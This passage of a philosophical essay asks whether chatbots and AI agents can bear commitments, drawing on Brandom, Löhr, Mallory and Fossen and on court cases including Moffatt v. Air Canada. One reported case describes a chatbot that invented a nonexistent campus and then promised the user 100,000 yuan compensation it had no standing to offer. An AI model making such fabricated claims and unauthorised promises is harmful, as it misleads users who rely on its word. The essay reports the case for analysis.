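The agent's advantages have a drawback, because the museum owns the agent's memory, sets its permissions and can delete its notes. The more the agent's identity depends on those records, the harder it is to distinguish the agent from the museum acting through its software, which is what the agent is under the proxy account.

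### Could somebody else supply the missing half?

On the recognition account, the party who holds a model to its commitment doesn't have to be a user. If the teacher can't do this, perhaps a developer, an institution or another model can.

Anthropic has come closest to addressing a model as a party. Its published constitution for Claude describes the character and values it wants the model to have. In a passage that the Prindle Institute quotes, the company says it tries to explain its reasoning because it wants Claude "to understand and ideally agree". In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them.

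Anthropic is answerable for these commitments at least to the public that reads them, but that doesn't make them commitments to Claude. If a man promises his neighbor that he will feed her cat, the promise is about the cat but made to the neighbor, and she can complain if he forgets. For Anthropic's commitments to be made to Claude, Claude would have to be able to hold Anthropic to them. An interview before retirement lets Claude state its preferences, but doesn't give it that ability.

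Asking for Claude's agreement goes further, because it treats Claude as someone whose agreement matters. But Anthropic also trains the model that agrees. As with the drug that makes people accept authority, the agreement is worth something only if Claude would refuse when the reasons were bad.

Even if Anthropic and Claude recognize each other, Brandom's principle about chains of recognition gives the teacher a reason to recognize Claude but doesn't make Claude recognize her. Anthropic could instead hold Claude to its promise about the workshop, but it would have to attribute that promise to Claude, and it normally doesn't know the conversation took place.

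The developer and the teacher may also be dealing with different parties. The constitution describes a character, and the promise about retirement is to preserve weights, but the teacher was dealing with one conversation or with the museum's agent. Even a developer that fully recognized the character or the weights might not have recognized the party that made the promise to the teacher.

An institution could at least help people tell the parties apart. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a "thin" problem of AI identity, which is how to connect an AI's actions to the human principal behind it. Solving even this problem requires distinguishing AIs from one another, because otherwise people may blame the wrong principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses proposals for registers of AI agents. In Werbach's proposal, basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, and the next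 tier would record its function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. Wickramaratna proposes "registered AI entities" that would persist over time and act under delegated permissions without necessarily being legal persons.

With such a register, the teacher could identify exactly which agent had promised her twenty places, and a regulator could suspend that agent's permissions. But registration only lets people keep track of an agent, as an army's register does with its horses. The proposals tie each agent to a responsible human or company because the agent isn't expected to answer for itself.

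An institution could give an agent a more active role. A museum might authorize its booking agent to confirm school groups, and require a clerk to approve the agent's bookings for a month if it made a careless mistake. The agent could contest this penalty by producing its records. If the agent objected that the staff had sold places it was holding, they would have to answer to it. Within this job, the agent and the staff would each have standing to hold the other to some commitments.

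This seems to be the kind of arrangement Fenoglio leaves open. Whether it created commitments for the agent would still depend on how the agent used its role. If the agent objected at random and accepted every penalty, fair or unfair, the staff would soon, and rightly, dismiss its objections as a nuisance.

The formula doesn't require either party to be human. Suppose the school has its own agent, which agrees with the museum's agent on twenty places at £5 each. The museum's agent then charges £6. The school's agent objects and quotes the agreement, and the museum's agent checks its records and refunds the difference. If the two respond like this across many disputes, including ones where the complaint is unfair, then on the thin reading they recognize each other, and by Brandom's account they would be a community of two.

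Fenoglio denies this. He cites experiments in which Ashery and colleagues observed conventions emerging among interacting models, and holds that such patterns count as norms only when humans later take them up. In his view, an exchange that no human ever reads may have effects but has no communicative standing, and leaving humans out of one step only delays the point at which somebody interprets the result.

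Suppose nobody looks at the agents' messages until March. Fenoglio has to say either that the January overcharge broke no agreement until March, or that the reader in March makes it true that the overcharge broke one in January. The second answer has something in common with Brandom's recollection, in which later judges decide what an earlier norm required. But the reader in March resembles the anthropologist among the islanders. She can discover that the agents were holding each other to their agreement, but her reading can't make it so. Whether there was an agreement in January therefore depends on what the agents were doing in January.

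The agents use words like "twenty" and "Friday", whose meanings come from human speakers, so it would not follow that they had invented a practice from nothing. But a child also inherits her words, and she can still make a promise with them.

A more serious problem arises if both agents run on the same weights. The formula requires two different parties. If a party is the model itself, the museum's agent and the school's agent are the same party, and its agreement with itself can't show whether it is right or only seems right to itself. If a party is a single conversation or an agent with its own memory, the two agents are different parties, but they may have the same blind spots. If one makes an error about the price, the other may miss it, so each is a weaker check on the other than the teacher would be.

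## If the model is not bound, what do users' attributions achieve?

Suppose the museum's chatbot neither recognizes its users nor acknowledges anything it tells them. On the recognition account, it then has no commitment about whether the museum is open on Monday, and the visitor who finds the door shut cannot give it one by typing "You told me it was open". There are four main accounts of what his complaint may still achieve.

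| Account | Who owes the visitor an answer? | What is his complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The museum | A real complaint that reaches the museum through its chatbot |
| Responsibility gap | The chatbot, if we broaden our idea of responsibility, and otherwise perhaps nobody | A real complaint without a suitable target |
| Make-believe | Nobody inside the game | A move in a game |
| Farcical practice | Nobody, according to whoever calls the practice farcical | Part of a show that some people may take seriously |

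### The company's word

The proxy account has the most supporters. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes several of them, including Philip Nickel. Nickel wrote in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody, and that it is "absurd" to hold the computer accountable. Green and Michel proposed in 2022 that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

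The engineers who trained the model seem the wrong party to hold to what the museum's chatbot says, since they have probably never heard of the museum. The museum decided to let the chatbot answer visitors. Because a museum can have commitments through those who act for it, all four conditions can hold between it and the visitor. The visitor may not even have to redirect his complaint. People say "You told me it was open" to clerks they have never spoken to before, and by "you" they mean the museum.

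In a Canadian case, for example, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot answered that people who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applying after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

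In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

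The ruling supports the proxy account less directly than it may seem. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to give a customer accurate information. It didn't find that the airline had promised a refund. Its comparison with a static page also makes the chatbot look more like a notice containing a mistake than a spokesman. The company is responsible for the chatbot's words in either case.

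The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, went further in May 2026. The website chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors, but not specialists. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training texts did not contain the error. The court held that the answers were still the company's own conduct. Aesthetify could tell the chatbot how to respond, and had shown this after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court also rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, which DLA Piper (2026) compares with Air Canada's argument.

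Courts disagree more about search engines. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for an AI summary that wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. The court reasoned that the summary contained claims found in none of the pages it cited, so Google had composed it and not just retrieved it (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). Four days later, a Berlin court declined to treat such summaries as the search engine's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026).

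In a Chinese case, a chatbot made an explicit promise that nobody had to keep. A man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it replied, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan", according to City News Service, and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025.

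CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports the court's reasons. Chinese law lets only people and organizations make binding declarations of intent, so the chatbot could not have made one. The promise was not the developer's either, because the chatbot was not its agent or messenger and there was no evidence that the developer had used it to convey an intention to pay. The court added that Liang could not reasonably have relied on the promise, given how such systems work.

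These cases suggest that the proxy account is limited to what a chatbot says about its deployer's own services. Air Canada and Aesthetify had let their chatbots answer customers' questions about those services, whereas Liang's chatbot answered questions about anything. The museum's opening hours are like the airline's fares in this respect. If the visitor had asked the same chatbot whether it would rain on Monday, it would be much harder to argue that the museum had committed itself to the answer.

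Suppose a clerk at the museum had offered the visitor £10,000 if she turned out to be wrong. She would probably have had no authority to bind the museum, but she herself would have made a reckless promise. In Liang's case, the court found nobody who had made the promise. Its finding about the chatbot rests on Chinese law, which could change, just as the common law on married women's contracts did. But if the chatbot also fails the conditions of the recognition account, there was no one Liang could hold to the promise he received.

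### Löhr's gap

Löhr thinks this kind of situation will become common. He calls it a "speech act responsibility gap", in which people look for someone to hold to a statement or promise and nobody is a suitable target. He starts from the fact that speech creates duties to particular people. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to her to be right and to have a good reason for saying it. A stranger who didn't hear you normally has no complaint, whereas someone who drives drunk is answerable to society at large.

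His main examples involve Alexa 2.0, an imaginary household assistant that takes about a year to adapt to its owner:

- The owner orders chocolate and gets socks. Amazon owes the apology, because Alexa only passed on the order, and here Löhr accepts the proxy account.
- Alexa says that the sun is shining, and it isn't. Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible, since it sold a device that has to make mistakes in order to learn.
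- The owner tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technician finds no defect and can't make the device learn what its owner needs.
- Alexa promises to buy a new product when it comes out, and fails to. The owner wants to know why, but Amazon can only check whether the program works as it should.

If the mistakes continued for months, Amazon would be liable for a defective product. But Amazon would then have broken its own promise about the device, not Alexa's promise to buy something.

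Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or deny that they really speak. He prefers the first, because he thinks the second would leave us without any language for what chatbots do. We say that Alexa promised, and a promise without obligations is hard to make sense of. He thinks this also makes the responsibility gap harder to close than the one some philosophers find in crashes of self-driving cars. We can call a crash an accident and stop looking for a culprit, but calling something a promise implies that somebody is bound by it.

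Much of this depends on the assistant learning from its owner. The museum's visitor may use the chatbot once, and nobody has asked him to train it. Its weights also stay fixed while he uses it, so the museum can't ask him to be patient while the chatbot learns about him. If Alexa stopped learning, Amazon would lose the same excuse. Amazon could still say that it couldn't predict each answer, but Aesthetify made that defense, and the court in Hamm held that influence over the chatbot's answers in general was enough.

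Even where a system does learn, the excuse may lessen blame, but it doesn't remove a commitment. A clerk on her first day may be forgiven for giving the wrong opening hours, but she still has to correct her answer. A company can likewise make commitments about events it doesn't control, as insurers do when they cover storm damage. If Amazon promised to pay for any dinner that Alexa left cold, the device's owner would have a claim against Amazon that his neighbors didn't. Amazon would owe the duty to a particular person, as Löhr requires.

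He could reply that Amazon would then be only a guarantor. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan may have to repay it, but the friend is the one who borrowed the money, and if she defaults, she owes the guarantor and the lender an apology. Similarly, if Amazon paid the owner, the owner's question, "Why did you say you'd buy it?", would still be unanswered.

This is a real difference, but it leaves a gap only if somebody is in the borrower's position. When a manufacturer refunds the price of a faulty barometer, nobody thinks the barometer still owes an apology. If Alexa is more like the barometer, a company that accepts liability and explains what it can has given the owner everything they have a right to. Once the company has fully accepted liability, a gap remains only if the chatbot made a promise of its own, and we are assuming it didn't. Where companies decline liability, as Liang's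 did, users can be left with nobody to complain to, but this shows that no one has vouched for the answer, not that the chatbot has.

Löhr's worry about language remains. If chatbots don't make promises, we need to explain why it is so natural and useful to talk as though they do.

### Promises in make-believe

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) proposes that people use these words in make-believe. Mallory notes that on most theories of meaning, the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless. Yet anyone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory wants to explain this learning, and how people behave with chatbots, without giving up those theories.

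He adapts Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players of a game should imagine. An actor can use a banana as Brutus's dagger, regardless of what the farmer grew it for. In Walton's own example, cracks in a rock happen to spell the start of a story about three bears, and a reader can enjoy the story although nobody wrote it. We can also learn about the world from some make-believe. A person who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine a boot, but she learns where the town is.

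On this view, the museum's visitor imagines that a helpful member of staff is telling him the opening hours. In the game, this character is committed to the museum's opening at ten, so "You told me it was open" is a fair complaint to make to it. It would not be fair to complain that the character had promised him free coffee, because nothing in the chat makes that part of the game. His attributions can therefore be right or wrong even though nothing outside the game corresponds to them, just as children pretending that the carpet is lava can be wrong about who has stepped in it. A reader who rejects Mallory's claim about meaning can still accept this account of commitment, holding that the chatbot's sentence really means that the museum opens at ten and that only the commitment is make-believe.

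But users don't always seem to be playing. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such programs could induce "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory thinks the secretary was more likely imagining that ELIZA was an intelligent being. A person can rationally imagine that a program is one while believing that it isn't, whereas Weizenbaum's diagnosis has her believing something she had every reason to know was false.

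That is a plausible reading of the secretary, but it won't fit every user, and Mallory accepts that some are deluded. Strong feelings don't settle which users are playing, since people also cry at films. What users do next is better evidence. A visitor who types an angry complaint to the chatbot and then telephones the museum for a refund behaves like someone who knew all along that the character couldn't owe him anything. Liang, by contrast, took his chatbot's promise to court. A visitor who thinks he is chatting with a clerk isn't playing a game with a chatbot, because he doesn't know he is talking to a chatbot.

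The museum can't excuse itself by saying that the chatbot's character is make-believe either. If a theme park guide dressed as a pirate tells visitors that the ship sails at three, and there is no ship at three, the visitors can complain to the park even though the pirate is fictional. Similarly, the museum may still have told the visitor that it would be open, even if the chatbot's character is fictional.

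Sambrotta agrees that make-believe helps explain how people respond to chatbots, but he calls the outputs themselves "degenerate speech acts". He draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued that a speech act succeeds only if certain conditions hold. For example, a passer-by can't marry a couple by saying the words of the ceremony. In Sambrotta's view, a chatbot's assertion fails similarly, because there is no agent who could take on the commitment. He considers it a separate kind of act, with the outward form of an assertion but none of the usual commitments, rather than simply a bad assertion like a clerk's guess.

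This classification covers the visitor who mistakes the chatbot for a clerk, since it doesn't depend on what he imagines. But we learn more from it about what his attribution fails to do than about what it achieves. Sambrotta also rejects the proxy account, because in typical exchanges nobody can clearly identify the party the system speaks for. That seems true of Liang's chatbot but not of the museum's. "We open at ten" could be a degenerate speech act if we count it as the chatbot's, and an ordinary assertion if we count it as the museum's.

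### Farcical practices

In *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, Fossen calls a social practice "farcical" when people outwardly treat it as creating commitments but, in the view of some scorekeeper, it doesn't create them. He describes his reading of Brandom as "agonistic", from the Greek word for a contest, because he thinks participants in a social practice compete over its standards as well as cooperate.

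Fossen is responding to Robert Pippin, who objected that Brandom's example of the Queen's shilling implies that a commitment is genuine as long as people in an existing practice treat it as one. Fossen asks us to imagine that neither the recruiters nor the drunk man believes that a man can enlist without knowing it. They all pretend that he can, and expect the army to punish him if he stays at home. It doesn't follow that he is committed, or that the army is entitled to punish him. So Brandom's theory leaves room to criticize a practice that everyone goes along with.

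The museum's complaints process could also be a farce. The visitor complains, the chatbot apologizes and promises to be more careful, and the software marks the case as resolved. The staff know that the apology commits nobody to anything. The visitor half knows it too, but he has no other way to complain.

Fossen imagines participants secretly admitting to an observer that they are pretending. Such private opinions are useful evidence of whether a commitment is genuine, but people can be cynical about a genuine commitment or sincere about one that isn't. For example, a couple who marry for a visa may laugh about their vows and still owe each other support.

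A better method is to compare what a practice is supposed to do with what it does. Fossen points out that Brandom's description of the shilling hints at this comparison. Officially, the coin replaced a signature for men who could not write, but in fact it let disguised officers trap drinkers. The museum's staff could likewise check whether anyone reads the complaints, and whether a justified one has ever led to a refund or a corrected answer. If none has, the complaints procedure is a sham, however well the chatbot apologizes. The visitor would find this harder to check, but he could start by making the same complaint twice.

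This method works well for the museum's part in the practice, because the museum could have commitments and may be dodging them, but it can't show whether the chatbot has any. To find that out, the participants would have to check whether the chatbot treats fair complaints differently from unfair ones, and agree on what recognition requires. Fossen himself holds that what a practice is like depends on perspective. Anyone who calls a practice farcical is keeping score on the people in it, and they can demand reasons. The visitor's friend, who thinks that complaining to the chatbot is silly, would have to point to the conditions the chatbot fails to meet. Her charge of farce would then follow from her view of the chatbot, so it wouldn't add support for that view.

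Treating a chatbot as committed can begin as a farce and later have real effects. If a museum began to honor whatever its chatbot told visitors, they could complain when it failed to do so and expect a remedy. But they would be enforcing the museum's commitments, not the chatbot's.

### Recognition without return

So far the visitor has at worst wasted his time. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that people who treat chatbots as moral agents also wrong themselves. It builds on Stephen Darwall's account of demands, in which a person who makes a demand asserts her own standing and acknowledges the standing of the person she addresses.

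Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To treat something as a moral agent is to accept that it has authority to make claims on you.
2. Accepting the authority of something that can't accept yours in return is an act of submission.
3. Current chatbots cannot accept anyone's authority, because they lack moral and rational attitudes.
4. Therefore, people who treat chatbots as moral agents submit to them, and so fail to respect themselves.

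Van der Rijt and colleagues illustrate submission with the legend that the emperor Caligula wanted to appoint his horse Incitatus as consul. Senators who had to listen to the horse's "advice" would have humiliated themselves by deferring to a creature that could not respect them back. Nobody would mistake Incitatus for a colleague, but people can much more easily mistake a chatbot for one because it produces the usual signs of respect.

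They don't object to every use of a chatbot. Asking one for the weather forecast in Oslo is harmless, and so is occasionally thanking a toaster. A complaint is different because the person making it wants the other party to sincerely acknowledge that something went wrong, as well as provide a remedy. Human helpdesk staff often recite company policy mechanically, but they are capable of sincere acknowledgment, and some of them offer it.

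The argument is most convincing about users who take orders or moral guidance from a chatbot, and less convincing about users who complain to one. The senators deferred to the horse Incitatus, whereas a visitor who types "You told me it was open" is insisting that the chatbot answer to him. He may be wrong to think that it can, but that mistake would be foolish rather than servile. Van der Rijt and colleagues could reply that every demand also acknowledges the standing of whoever receives it. That may be true, but a user can overestimate what a chatbot understands without ranking himself below it.

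Their conclusion is also broad. They think asking a chatbot for the most reliable sources on the Middle East offends the user's dignity, because the question presupposes a judgment that a chatbot can't make. But people can rely on a selection without granting authority to whatever made it. Someone who reads the top result of a library search trusts the ranking, perhaps unwisely, but doesn't demean herself.

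The helpdesk case suggests that the organization deploying the chatbot is a better target for criticism than the user. Van der Rijt and colleagues observe that companies often make human staff hard to reach, and that dismissing a person's complaints as unworthy of consideration offends his dignity. A museum that sends every complaint to a chatbot, with no staff behind it, comes close to dismissing complaints in this way. If so, the museum has failed to respect the visitor, and he shows some self-respect by persisting.

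### Regard that expects nothing back

In *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, Juchniewicz (2024) denies that recognition has to be mutual. Her chief example, taken from Nolen Gertz, is how American soldiers in Iraq became attached to their bomb-disposal robots. They treated the robots as teammates, held funerals for some of them and risked their lives to save them. Gertz explained this as solidarity with machines that did a soldier's job. Juchniewicz objects that nobody would risk their life for a cash machine, though it does a bank clerk's job.

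She looks instead to vulnerability and resistance. A robot can be destroyed, but destroying it takes violence, and she thinks this is enough to awaken moral feelings even in people who know it feels no pain. She combines this with Arto Laitinen's idea of recognition as "adequate regard", in which one party responds to features of another that deserve a response. The other party needn't respond or even notice, so on this model people can recognize animals, institutions and works of art.

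This is a good reply to the charge that one-sided recognition is always submission. A museum guard who steps between a vandal and a painting shows regard for the painting without submitting to it. But adequate regard depends on the features a thing actually has. Juchniewicz relies heavily on the effects machines have on people, and these are not enough, since people can have strong feelings about things that don't merit them. It is also unclear which feature of the museum's chatbot corresponds to the robot's vulnerability, since the visitor can't damage the chatbot and it can resist him only by arguing.

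More importantly, adequate regard differs from recognition in Brandom's sense. The guard doesn't suppose that the painting can bind itself, and the soldiers presumably did not hold their robots to promises. Someone could appeal to adequate regard to defend a visitor's courtesy or affection toward the chatbot, but not his claim that it owes him an explanation.

Juchniewicz also reports Rosalie Waelen's argument that a facial-recognition system can harm a person's self-development by misclassifying him, if he sees it as able to give or withhold respect. A chatbot that kept telling the visitor he had misread its answer, when he hadn't, might likewise shake his confidence in his own memory. This effect would result from his treating the chatbot as a speaker, and wouldn't require it to recognize or despise anyone.

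Löhr has a more practical reason for keeping normative language. He and Dennis make a prudential case for designing "entitled" chatbots, arguing that robot "rights" can improve human well-being. In his paper on responsibility gaps, Löhr suggests that users probably want their exchanges with chatbots to involve commitments. Users can then build up a stock of shared, mostly true claims and complain when the chatbot adds a false one.

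The teacher who asked for thirty lunches for twenty pupils might benefit from such a design. If she treats the chatbot as entitled to know which number is right, she will answer its question, and her pupils will get the right number of lunches. Van der Rijt and colleagues would not accept this benefit as a sufficient defense, because they regard a willingness to put one's interests above one's dignity as a typical failure of self-respect. But the teacher need not be giving up any dignity, since people fill in required boxes on forms every day without supposing that the forms have authority over them.

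A prudential reason can therefore justify acting as if the chatbot had entitlements or commitments, but only as long as the pretense helps. For example, a visitor who believes the chatbot itself owes him for a wasted morning may keep arguing with it when he would do better to write to the museum.
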